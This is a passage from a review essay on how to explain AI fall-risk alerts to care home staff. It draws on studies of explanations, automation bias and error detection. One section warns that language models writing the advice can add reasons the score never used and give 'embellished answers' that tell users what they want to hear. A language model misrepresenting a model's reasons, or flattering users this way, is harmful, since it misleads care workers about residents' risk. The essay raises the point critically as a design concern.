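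The sedative is the largest item on the scorecard and the one the care worker has least power over, because she can't change the dose or hold back a tablet. She can watch for drowsiness or unsteadiness in the resident, write down when it happens, and tell the senior, who can ask a nurse or the prescriber to review the medicine. If the prescriber is a GP whose surgery is closed until Monday, the message has to get through several handovers, so it should be in writing.

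She can do the most about the toilet trips. She can leave a light on, clear the path, and offer help at bedtime and whenever she hears the resident get up. She can also ask whether passing urine hurts. A sudden increase in trips may be a sign of infection, but a new water tablet or a late cup of tea can also cause it, and a nurse or doctor has to find out which.

The sedative contributes the most points and the toilet trips the second most, but a care worker can do the most about the toilet trips before morning. Feature attributions, such as lists of Shapley values, usually put the largest contribution at the top, which suits someone checking the model. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, suspected that reversing such a list could change people's decisions, though they did not test it.

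### Why a true reason can lead nowhere

*Sibyl* has some of the most detailed evidence on this problem, although it is about child welfare rather than elder care. Zytek and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in Colorado who decide which reports of suspected child abuse to investigate. A model with 461 factors gave each case a score from 1 to 20. The screeners were trained professionals who decided in teams, so they were better placed than a care worker alone on a corridor. But like care workers, they had no background in data science, and they spent only five to ten minutes on a case.

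#### Numbers with nothing to compare them to

One team told Zytek and colleagues that they understood the score too poorly to use it properly. The score reflected how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years, but the screeners had to decide whether to investigate now.

Percentages caused similar trouble in Belgium. Over two sessions, Sirka Kacafírková, Polak and colleagues (*Trustworthy enough?*, 2023) showed three call operators, three home nurses and members of an ethics board mock-ups of a system that advises on alarms from people's homes. The system gave a percentage for each of four responses: call an ambulance, send a nurse, send an informal carer or dismiss the alarm. Participants found the percentages hard to interpret. A figure of 60% beside "send a nurse" could mean that 60% of similar alarms had needed a nurse, or that the system was 60% sure of its advice.

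The operators also said they would begin to doubt their own skills if they disagreed with the percentages. Yet they listened for things the system could not detect, such as a nervous voice or laboured breathing. People can therefore discount better evidence because of a number nobody understands.

In the fall alert, "47.5%" needs at least a time period and a comparison. The figure means more to a worker who knows that a resident with none of the four factors would have a risk of about 5%.

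#### Factors that predict but do not cause

A screener noticed that the model counted two parents' missing dates of birth as lowering the risk, "which I can't imagine is protective". Perhaps dates were missing more often for families the agency had hardly dealt with before. Whatever the reason, a screener could not act on this factor.

Factors that sound like causes are more dangerous. Several screeners had asked for a tool to show what would lower a child's risk, and the researchers built one that let them change the factors and see the new score. The screeners then worried that people might think it was suggesting actions or showing causes. The equivalent for the fall alert is "without the new sedative, there would have been no alert". This correctly describes the model, but a tired worker could read it as a reason to skip tonight's tablet, and suddenly stopping some sedatives causes withdrawal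 symptoms.

A factor that causes nothing can still help staff decide whom to check on. It can't tell them what to change.

#### Factors outside the worker's role

"Report it" is a useful instruction only if someone receives the report and acts on it. In a home with no nurse, the sedative entry depends on the senior answering the phone and contacting the GP, and on the GP looking at the prescription. If either of them usually does nothing, staff will soon stop reporting. A supplier can't see whether these people respond, so the operator has to put a name or job title beside each factor that a care worker can't deal with herself.

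#### Labels written for the model

Software often stores facts as statements marked true or false. The child-welfare tool at first displayed them that way, and one participant asked for "a positive statement" instead. The researchers changed "child has siblings: false" to "child does not have siblings". *Pyreal* (2023) describes software that makes such conversions and was used in the same child-welfare work.

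*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on projects in five fields, including surgery and satellite monitoring. In all five, confusion about the factors fed into the model was a major obstacle to using it. In child welfare, these factors caused more confusion and distrust than the type of model or explanation, even though people had chosen them by hand and described them in ordinary language.

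They propose four properties that a factor may need before someone outside data science can use it. The examples below apply them to a care home.

| Property | What it requires | A label that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes the reader knows | NTF_7d |
| Human-worded | The way the reader would naturally put it | Toilet trips above usual: TRUE |
| Understandable | Something real that the reader can reason about | Logarithm of weekly toilet trips |
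| Meaningful | A believable link with the outcome | Care plan last edited on a Tuesday |

"Up to the toilet four times a night, usually twice" and "she fell on Sunday" both meet all four criteria, but the second may still leave the worker with nothing to do. Zytek and colleagues left actionability and causation off their list because they thought both needed separate discussion. Rewording a label makes the factor easier to understand, but it doesn't make the factor any easier to change.

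They also found that satellite specialists were confused when a display did not distinguish real readings from values that software had filled in. If someone unplugs a resident's sensor for two nights, the system may insert her average movement for those nights. A worker who reads "usual movement on Monday and Tuesday" can then rule out a problem even though the sensor recorded nothing.

#### Explanations that arrive too late

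The Belgian participants said that people who handle alarms often have no time to look into the reasons for a recommendation, and the nurses thought most sensor data irrelevant in an emergency. Participants wanted to learn how the system worked and when it updated. Call operators also wanted to know how their answers to the system's questions changed the recommendation. They could act on that information because they controlled the answers.

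Slow updates can also make an explanation late. Suppose the resident's toilet trips doubled on Tuesday but the system recalculates scores on Fridays. The explanation is accurate when it reaches the care worker, but a possible infection has gone unchecked for three days.

### What researchers have tried with staff

Researchers have put explanations of call rankings into daily use in nursing homes. *Explaining call recommendations in nursing homes* (2022) describes a mobile app that recommends how to prioritise residents' calls and gives staff the reasons, along with notifications and information about the resident. Twelve residents and four healthcare professionals took part in the design. After four months of use, the researchers did a final evaluation with 12 participants.

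They concluded that the app was a valuable tool for more accurate and efficient decisions. Twelve people can say whether an app is useful, but it is hard to establish a gain in accuracy without comparing calls handled with and without the explanations. The researchers also report that the app encouraged staff to give feedback and add notes, which increased their confidence in it. This may be the more important result, because a worker who writes "she rings when her daughter has just left" beside a call has used the explanation and helped the next worker.

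In the child-welfare study, 13 screeners later tried the redesigned tool on seven written cases. They marked the list of factors as helpful in 92% of their case analyses and the what-if tool in 16%. The researchers had generated the factor data artificially, and they did not measure whether the screeners made better decisions. A list can feel helpful because it matches what the reader already thinks. The most common reason people gave for trusting the model was that its score agreed with the screener's intuition.

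Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *The AI-DEC*, asked workers to build their own explanations from a deck of cards. The cards covered what an explanation contains, what form it takes, when it appears and whether the worker can reply. Sixteen people in the United States took part for about an hour each: six in health care, five in finance and five in management.

Ten of the 16 participants designed explanations that would help them plan what to do next. A radiologist, for instance, wanted recommendations for the "safest" next steps. None of the ten worked in management, where software already made the final decisions about things like shifts. Several participants in management designed explanations that would let them step in, for example when the system was unsure.

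All six health workers were doctors, so the study offers little direct evidence about care staff. Care staff may be free to decide how to respond to an alert, in which case they need help with the next step. But if an app gives them a list of tasks and a manager checks that every task is ticked off, they need a way to say that the list is wrong.

#### Two German projects

Meske and colleagues observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care during their normal shifts, choosing people with different qualifications and language backgrounds. The staff wanted concrete examples, videos and explanations tied to the person they were caring for. They preferred wording that sounded like "advice from a colleague". None asked how the algorithm worked, whereas the Dutch care professionals had wanted at least the option of finding out.

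One of the German participants asked for "phrasing aids" because untrained colleagues often hesitate to write anything in the records. A good explanation could therefore also give a worker a sentence she can use to justify what she did. This is a modest way of making an explanation actionable, but it matters to someone who is writing in her second language and expects an inspector to read the record.

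The researchers also interviewed six AI experts and turned the results into ten design principles and five mock-up screens. Mock-ups can't show whether staff would respond better to a real alert.

*ExpliCareNEXT* (Hermann, van Ledden and colleagues, 2025) describes a related project that shares several researchers with the other project, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The planned system would help supervisors set priorities and suggest actions suited to caregivers' skills and language. Early interviews, observations and workshops suggested that statistical explanations alone would not be enough. The team added Anchors, a method that finds a simple rule under which similar cases nearly always get the same output.

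For the invented fall model, such a rule could be "a new sedative and a recent fall always set off an alert". It is faithful to the model and easy to remember. But only the alert is certain, and a resident with just those two factors has about a 27% risk of falling. The German caregivers expected firm reasoning about particular situations, while the AI gave probabilities, so they might easily take such a rule as a prediction that the resident will fall.

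Hermann and colleagues also warn that caregivers who are not fluent in the system's language may follow its advice blindly or reject it altogether. They planned field studies of how the system affects work and decisions, and noted that few researchers had measured whether explanations make decisions more accurate.

### When a language model writes the advice

Language models can turn a list of factors into the friendly, specific advice that the German staff asked for, in whichever language they read best. But they can also add reasons that played no part in the score. For example, a model given the resident's three factors might write: "She is at high risk because her new sedative is making her unsteady and she may be dehydrated. Encourage her to drink this evening."

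The score contains nothing about dehydration. Following the advice may cause more trips to the toilet in the dark. The score also does not show that the sedative was making her unsteady.

An added reason can be harmful even if it is true. One of the AI experts Meske and colleagues interviewed pointed out that generative AI may add something correct that was not part of the original result. For instance, it may find in the care plan that the resident has poor eyesight and mention this among the reasons for the alert. The worker would then assume that the 47.5% already takes the resident's poor eyesight into account. It doesn't, so the worker's own estimate should be higher.

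Meske and colleagues sensibly allow designers to leave out detail as long as what remains is true of the model, and to simplify if they make that clear, but never to misrepresent the model by presenting reasons or causes it does not support. The eyesight note can stay on the screen under a separate heading, such as "also worth checking, not part of the score".

That line is hard to enforce in generated text. Software can compare the factors a message names with the factors the model used, and block any that don't match. It may miss the difference between "she has a new sedative" and "her sedative is making her unsteady", so a person still has to read samples. The advice is also more convincing when it sounds like a colleague's, and another expert warned that a model that tends to produce what users want to hear may give "embellished answers".

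For a small model, the operator may not need generated text. Only seven combinations of factors on the fall scorecard set off an alert. A nurse could write all seven messages in an afternoon, and a translator could put them into the languages that staff read. Generated text is easier to justify when a model uses hundreds of factors, but mistakes in the text are also hardest to spot in that case.

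### When nobody is free to respond

Better wording can't help if staff have no time to act on it. Kampel and colleagues don't make this point directly, but their findings support it. They conclude from interviews and observation in Austrian and international care facilities that explainability is more than technical transparency. Care workers and residents were more concerned with whether a system worked reliably and whether they could contest it or work around it than with details of the model. The researchers trace bias to staffing, institutional priorities and buildings as well as to data.

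Suppose "look in more often" means visiting each of four residents hourly through a ten-hour night, at five minutes a visit. That takes 200 minutes, more than three hours of the time that the care worker and her one colleague have for the whole floor. Rewording the alert won't give them more time. An alert that nobody has time to follow still leaves a record that someone was warned, and the worker may have to answer for it after a fall.

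Designers can reply that they make explanations and do not set rotas. Meske and colleagues take roughly this position. They noted staffing and shift constraints during their fieldwork but left them out of the five dimensions of their design. They treated these constraints as conditions that shape what staff need, and would adapt the explanation to them. Staff accepted more detail on quiet evenings but wanted "only the bottom line" when they were busy.

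This reply is partly right, because a short alert that names one useful action does save time. Helping with a toilet trip that will happen anyway takes less time than ten hourly checks, and the day shift can follow up the sedative. But the operator is responsible for both the alert and the rota. Before switching the system on, the operator should add up the minutes that the suggested actions would take on an ordinary night. If staff don't have that much time, the operator has to find more staff, accept fewer alerts or ask for less after each one.

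### The alert before and after

Here is a technical version of the invented alert, with contributions measured against the home's average:

> HIGH FALL RISK. Probability 0.475. Psychotropic initiation +0.96. Nocturnal toileting frequency +0.63. Prior fall +0.40. Nutritional intake −0.04.

The rewritten version has two levels, a shorter form of the layered model. The care worker sees this first:

> The resident in room 12 has a high risk of falling this week. Tonight, offer her help to the toilet at bedtime and whenever she gets up. Clear the path, and put her slippers and walking frame within reach. Before you go home, tell the senior about the new sedative and the extra toilet trips. The senior will ask the GP to review the medicine and check for infection. Do not hold back any tablets. Ring the senior now if she is newly confused, very drowsy or in pain.

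If she taps "Why?", she sees the rest:

> The score is based on a fall on Sunday, a new sedative since Monday, and more night-time toilet trips than usual since Tuesday. In past records, residents with these signs had more falls, but that does not prove that the signs cause falls. About 48 in 100 residents with this score fell within a week, compared with 5 in 100 who had none of these signs. These figures come from other homes, and nobody has checked them here. The bathroom sensor does not identify who went in. If a visitor used the bathroom, or you disagree for another reason, you can write that here. The system only worked out the score, and a nurse wrote the advice.

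The toilet trips now come first because the care worker can do something about them tonight. The care worker reports the sedative to a named person at the end of the shift, and the message includes a warning against the most dangerous misreading. It no longer mentions missed meals because they hardly changed her score. Leaving out the sedative too would have shortened the message but hidden the factor that contributed most to her score.

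The sentence about the sensor follows *Remindful* (2026), on reminder systems for people with dementia and their caregivers. *Remindful* recommends that alerts make ambiguity clear and not present device data as direct evidence of decline. It also treats it as normal for several people to use the same device, which in a care home includes staff. If workers follow the alert and go with the resident each time, the sensor may record more movement than before, and next week's score could stay high partly because they helped.

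The rewrite is a draft until staff have tried it. To test it, a manager could show the first screen to a new agency worker for twenty seconds, take the tablet away and ask what she would do first.

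## Whether explanations help staff spot wrong advice

The twenty-second test shows whether a new agency worker understands the alert, but not whether she would notice a mistake in it. Suppose a decorator took down the bathroom sensors in rooms 12 and 14 and put each one back in the wrong room. The man in room 14 gets up six times a night, and the system would count his trips as those of the woman in room 12. The alert would be as clear as before, so a worker who followed it exactly would pass the manager's test, but the man in room 14 would walk to the toilet alone.

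One of the main reasons for giving staff explanations is to help them catch the AI's mistakes. In experiments so far, people have often liked the explanations, but few have become much better at rejecting wrong advice.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Staff rely on advice appropriately when they follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two ways people fail to do this. People with automation bias follow a tool even when other information they have contradicts it. People with algorithm aversion ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is right.

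A single alert based on a risk score is wrong if it rests on false or missing information that would have changed the advice, such as another resident's toilet trips. A week without a fall doesn't make the alert wrong, because only about 48 in 100 residents with the invented score fall within a week. A set of alerts is wrong if residents fall much more or less often than that figure implies.

Trust is an attitude, and people don't always act on it. In the rostering experiment in *Describe or Direct?* (O'Callahan, Sitters and colleagues, 2026), one student trusted the AI less after it made something up but carried on using it as before, "because you have to trust it in order for the thing to work". Satisfaction is an even poorer measure of appropriate reliance, since staff can be pleased with an explanation that misleads them.

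Agreement, the share of recommendations that staff follow, is easy to count and tempting to report. In the invented figures below, a care home tracks 100 recommendations before it adds explanations and 100 after. A nurse with the full records later judges that 80 of each 100 were right and 20 were wrong.

| | Right, followed | Right, rejected | Wrong, followed | Wrong, rejected | Agreement | Good decisions |
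|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 | 12 | 6 | 14 | 74 | 82 |
| With explanations | 72 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 88 | 76 |

Agreement rises from 74 to 88, but good decisions fall from 82 to 76 because staff follow four more right recommendations and ten more wrong ones. The home needs all four counts to see this, and it also has to decide how much each mistake matters. An unnecessary check takes five minutes and may disturb someone's sleep, while a missed one could leave someone on the floor until morning.

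A study that uses only correct advice can't show whether explanations help staff spot wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, and its researchers acknowledged that wrong advice could have different effects. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often also makes them more accurate, even if they never read the explanation.

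### Clinicians who saw a biased model's reasons

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians wrong advice on purpose. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

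The researchers asked each clinician to judge two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model they had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to also see an explanation, a heatmap that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which was a clue that something was wrong.

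Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have a modest benefit, but the study does not support relying on them to protect patients from a biased model.

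To use the clue, a clinician had to notice that the marked area was bone, know that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, and work out that the model was using it as a sign of age. A written explanation such as "Pneumonia likely because she is over 80" might have been easier to reject. The result is strong evidence about heatmaps but weaker evidence about written explanations, which care staff are more likely to get.

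A smaller experiment with specialists had a similar result. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. When they also saw a map of the areas that influenced the prediction, their accuracy was 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. This was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

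### Making people think before they accept advice

People may miss a mistake because they don't examine the explanation carefully. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people instead form a general impression of how good an AI is and treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. They tested cognitive forcing functions, which are ways to interrupt this habit.

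The 199 participants were adults in the United States doing paid online tasks. They looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI advised them and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and showed how much carbohydrate each suggested replacement would save and how closely its flavour matched.

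Whenever the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Participants could have caught the mistake by comparing the list with the picture and seeing that, say, the rice was missing.

Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

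| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Advice and explanation after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The AI made people more accurate overall, but much less accurate on the questions it got wrong. On those questions, people answered nearly half correctly without help, but only about one in twelve when they saw explained advice. The three forcing steps recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy, and none worked significantly better than the others.

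A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, but it rose by only one, so accuracy on the other questions probably fell. People who had to think first may have rejected some good advice too, although the overall difference is too small to be sure.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people did worse on the questions the AI got wrong if they trusted it more or said they would like to use the system often. A supplier that picks its design by asking staff which version they prefer may therefore pick the one that leads to the most mistakes.

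The forcing steps helped some people more than others. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking gave both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time, up from 2%. Other people went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient alone.

Most people in the experiment missed the mistake even though the explanation contained a visible clue to it. The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether the explanations made people follow wrong advice more often.

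Forcing steps would suit some care tasks better than others. A senior care worker reviewing a draft care plan could first write down the three things that matter most to the resident, then check the draft for them. A worker could note what she has seen of a resident that day before opening the weekly risk score. But a fall alert should identify the resident immediately, without a 30-second wait.

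### Nurses, shift planners and students

There is less research on nurses' decisions. *Contributions of Artificial Intelligence to Decision Making in Nursing* (Fernandes, Shinners and colleagues, 2026) includes only 13 studies of hospital nursing from a search up to August 2024, and six of those are reviews. Two newer experiments concern staff rosters. Making rosters is a typical job for the people who coordinate care, though a bad roster harms residents less directly than a missed fall.

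*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype on 16 hospital staff. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who plan shifts, and four were registered nurses. The prototype suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a particular nurse a day off. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without, while wearing glasses that recorded where they looked.

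Participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence in their decisions hardly changed. Yet 11 described the explanations as meaningful and useful. Three never noticed the explanations, which appeared in small grey text under each suggestion.

With explanations, participants spent a larger share of their viewing time on the suggestions and a smaller share on the shift plan, where the median fell from 71% to 64%. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations replaced checking and mainly reassured participants. That is plausible, but part of the change may be due to the extra text to read. The researchers also didn't measure whether the accepted suggestions were right, so we can't tell whether 4.5 of six was the right number to accept.

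The explanations gave participants little to examine. One consisted of the words "reduction of overstaffing, reduction of understaffing". A ward manager can't compare that with anything she knows. But she could dispute a statement that two nurses on Tuesday's late shift can give intravenous medicines if she knew that one nurse's certificate had lapsed.

O'Callahan and colleagues had 20 final-year medical imaging students in New Zealand repair faulty rosters. A language model generated descriptions of what was wrong with the roster for half of the 20 problems, and instructions for fixing it for the other half. The students preferred the instructions and reported more trust in them. They also asked for fewer new explanations when given instructions, typically generating 1.4 per problem compared with 2.0 for descriptions. They made fewer failed attempts and finished sooner with instructions,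 but those differences could be due to chance.

Several students learned to be selective. One stopped following the suggestions exactly and looked only at the parts of the roster they mentioned. Another hesitated over a change because it seemed "a bit mean to do that to that person", even though the person was imaginary.

The rostering software showed the students whether each attempted solution worked, so they soon found out if a suggestion was bad. A care worker who follows a bad suggestion about fall prevention may never find out. O'Callahan and colleagues also had no group without explanations and did not check the language model's output for accuracy. Their experiment therefore shows which kind of explanation students like, but not which kind helps them reject wrong advice.

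### What call workers did with miscalculated scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions made with a tool that gave no explanations. Since August 2016, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a score from 1 to 20 to help call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. This tool is different from the one Zytek and colleagues studied in Colorado. If a child's estimated risk of removal from home was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

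For a time, a software fault gave some cases the wrong score because database searches sometimes returned a zero for families that had a record. Most errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the flag that called for an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

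The workers did use the tool. Reports that would have been flagged went to investigation 58% of the time before it arrived and 71% afterwards. But they didn't follow it blindly:

- They investigated 66% of all flagged reports, and 57% of those flagged by mistake.
- Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others.
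- When a report should have had a flag, they investigated it about as often whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

The recalculated score is only an estimate, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a decision was right. The results of the investigations are a better check. Among the investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of the cases whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other cases. The call workers had apparently picked out families who needed help.

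The workers may not have known that they were correcting wrong scores. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the right information. A worker who weighed that evidence properly would have come closer to the correct score even without suspecting a fault. Whether or not she suspected one, she needed information that the fault hadn't affected.

The workers were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they showed no clear sign of discounting exaggerated scores, and they still investigated more than half of the reports flagged by mistake. Perhaps investigating unnecessarily felt safer than missing a report that needed it. Care staff who fear blame after a fall may well take unnecessary precautions for the same reason.

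De-Arteaga and colleagues thought explanations might have either helped or hindered staff in spotting the fault. The explanation "No previous reports about this family" would have looked absurd to a worker with four previous reports open on her screen, and someone might have found the fault sooner. But a neat summary might also have persuaded her not to open the records.

Later interviews at the same agency suggest that the workers managed without much understanding of the tool. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that they had little or no opportunity to learn about it or how to work with it. They were also unsure how to combine its prediction of long-term risk with their own assessment of a child's immediate safety. Their knowledge of the case seems to have protected them more than their knowledge of the model. However, the interviews took place years after the fault,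 and better training might have helped them further.

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), another study of child welfare, draws on close observation of caseworkers. They recognised that a tool automated part of a decision only when researchers explicitly asked them to think about it that way. People who don't realise that an algorithm produced a number are unlikely to look for an explanation of it, so an operator has to make sure staff know which figures on the screen come from a model before it decides how to explain them.

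Care homes may lack two conditions that were present in Allegheny County. First, call workers there had learned to decide without a score before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would do as well. The care sector loses almost a quarter of its staff a year, so many workers will soon have only ever done the job with alerts. Second, call workers saw a score for 92.5% of reports, including low scores. A fall alert appears only for residents above the threshold, so when the system misses someone, staff have no explanation to question.

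### Whether staff need explanations to answer for decisions

The usual argument for requiring explanations concerns responsibility, and it has three premises:

1. Staff have to answer for what they do with AI advice.
2. Nobody can fairly answer for advice she has no means of assessing.
3. An explanation gives her the means to assess it.

If all three are true, an operator that holds staff responsible owes them explanations.

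Staff have to answer for their decisions, as the Scottish guidance states, but an employer can change how much they answer for. The careworkers who met in Oxford wanted employers to take full responsibility for harm when staff had followed the procedures. A worker would then answer for going to see the resident and reporting what she found, and the operator would answer for the score. She would have less need to assess the score herself, though she could still help the resident by spotting a mistake.

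Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus, or trend towards one, on whether medical AI has to be explainable. They object that many arguments rest on the assumption that an unexplained tool makes the decision itself or is the only thing the clinician consults. They compare such tools with clinical guidelines and dispute that a clinician who uses an unexplained tool is failing in her duty of care.

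A care worker can fairly be held responsible for trusting advice only if she has some way to assess it, but an explanation is just one of several ways. She can answer for acting on a thermometer reading without knowing any electronics, because she knows that a hot drink can spoil the reading, and she can take it again or feel the resident's forehead. She has no comparable check on a fall score that comes with neither a reason nor an error rate and concerns a resident she met an hour ago. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for trusting that score.

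The claim that an explanation lets a care worker assess the advice is the weakest of the three. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study had a list that lacked the crucial ingredient, and most still got the answer wrong. Trained clinicians gained little or nothing from heatmaps that highlighted bone. An unfaithful explanation is worse than none, because it leads the worker to check something that didn't affect the score.

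Even so, the three evenings named in the earlier fall alert helped a worker who knew about the grandson's visits. An explanation can expose a mistake if it contains a fact that the reader can look up or check against what she has seen or heard, and if she has time to do so. A medical reason that only a nurse could question doesn't give other staff such a fact, even if it is true.

The argument therefore supports a duty to show staff the checkable facts behind a recommendation. It doesn't justify an operator buying an untested system, counting the explanation as a safeguard and leaving a care worker to catch the system's mistakes. Staff also want explanations for other reasons, such as discussing care with clients.

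### The case for relying on tests

A rival view holds that staff need to know how well a tool performs and where it fails, and that its reasons matter much less. Blackman and Veerapen name London as its leading advocate. He points out that doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands, including some drugs, because trials have shown that they work. The theories behind treatments have often proved less reliable than the trials. Choosing an explainable tool over a more accurate one can lead to deaths. Blackman and Veerapen place Floridi on the opposite side. He wanted to make explainability a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice.

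Under the rival view, care workers would get a short card about the system instead of a reason with every alert. The card might show how many warnings in 100 come before a fall, what kind of homes the system was tested in, and which residents it works badly for. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions that clinicians should ask before trusting an AI tool, and a manager could put most of them to a supplier. The questions include whether the tool was tested on patients like the clinician's own, what happens when the model is wrong, and who is accountable when it fails, but none is about how the model reached a particular result.

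Critics reply that a model's test results may not hold elsewhere. Drug trial results usually carry over from one hospital to another, but a model can do worse even in another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand, where the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen answer that the problem lies in the quality of the model and its data, and that users can find it by examining how the developers built and tested the model. They add that a sensible explanation can accompany a wrong result. This is a good answer for a hospital that has someone to examine the model. A care home may have to rely on tests done elsewhere until it gets figures for similar homes from the supplier or collects its own.

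Another objection is harder to answer: a test can't reveal a mistake about one resident tonight. The system may have performed well on 10,000 alerts and still have the wrong sensor in room 12. Defenders of testing can reply that stated limits cover this, and the rewritten alert does warn that the bathroom sensor doesn't identify who went in. But a general warning only helps the worker know what sort of mistake to look for. She has no reason to think that mistake might matter here unless she also knows that the toilet trips contributed to this score.

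Test results are also hard to communicate. Rollwagen and colleagues showed 16 participants forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need, with a shaded band around the line that was wider when the forecast was more uncertain. Many participants looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even after reading a note on how to interpret it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Participants' average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale.

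Defenders can fairly blame the chart for some of this. Rollwagen and colleagues cite research on skin cancer screening by Cao and colleagues, in which people adjusted their reliance more appropriately when they saw uncertainty as a frequency. "About 48 in 100 residents with this score fell within a week" uses that format, but a frequency alone doesn't answer the participant's question.

A more accurate tool doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because people respond to its output in ways that a test of the model alone can't predict. The biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' study did harm only because clinicians believed them. Testing therefore has to include the staff who use the tool, whether or not it comes with explanations.

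Staff may want both to follow a model's reasoning and to see how well it has performed. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, distinguish trust based on following the reasoning from trust based on the model's record. They interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a model that suggests which treatment a patient may need. The psychologists liked explanations that listed evidence for and against a suggestion, much as they would reason themselves. They were willing to rely on the model only for low-risk tasks, such as screening before an interview, and they asked for continuing results on how well it worked. Their caution was sensible, because a model's mistakes are harder to see when its reasoning looks familiar.

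The evidence favours putting tests first. A manager who learns that an alert is wrong far more often than the supplier claimed can switch it off, which protects residents even on nights when staff have no time to read explanations. An explanation that three of 16 people overlook does not give that protection. But the facts behind an alert cost little to display once the software has them, and they let a worker who knows the resident catch a mistake no test could have found. A home that has to choose should pay for the test, but it should also ask for the facts behind each alert.

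### How far the results apply to care staff

None of the experiments described here gave wrong advice to care workers about people in their care, so the results apply only partly to care staff. Some differences between the experiments and care work could make staff better than the participants at spotting wrong advice, while others could make them worse.

A biased model misled doctors, who know far more medicine than most care staff, so care staff are unlikely to do better with a medical explanation.

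However, those clinicians were reading about patients they had never met. Written cases keep experiments fair by giving everyone the same information, but they take away an experienced care worker's main advantage, her knowledge of the residents. The results from Allegheny County suggest that independent knowledge of a case can make up for a bad score. An agency worker on her first night doesn't have that knowledge, so the discouraging experiments are probably a better guide to how well she would spot wrong advice.

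Buçinca and colleagues' participants had little at stake, and 86% of those who described their education had a college degree or were studying for one. Care staff may take more trouble over a resident than those participants took over pictures of meals. Staff also have less time, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complicated tasks and time pressure may have increased overreliance. Students who had a laboratory computer and up to half an hour for each roster are a particularly poor guide to how staff would act when several residents call for help at once.

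The experiments also used far more wrong advice than a decent system should produce. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meal questions, and half the predictions clinicians saw came from biased models. If only one alert in fifty is wrong, a care worker may be out of the habit of looking for mistakes when one appears.

A care worker who notices that an alert is wrong may still follow it for fear of getting into trouble, a risk that participants in an experiment don't face.

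A good trial would use past cases from the home, so that staff know the residents but nobody gets worse care. The researchers should base some recommendations on deliberate errors in the data, such as another resident's sensor readings. They could assign staff at random to see the recommendation alone, with its reasons, with its error rate or with both. They could then report all four counts from the table of right and wrong advice.

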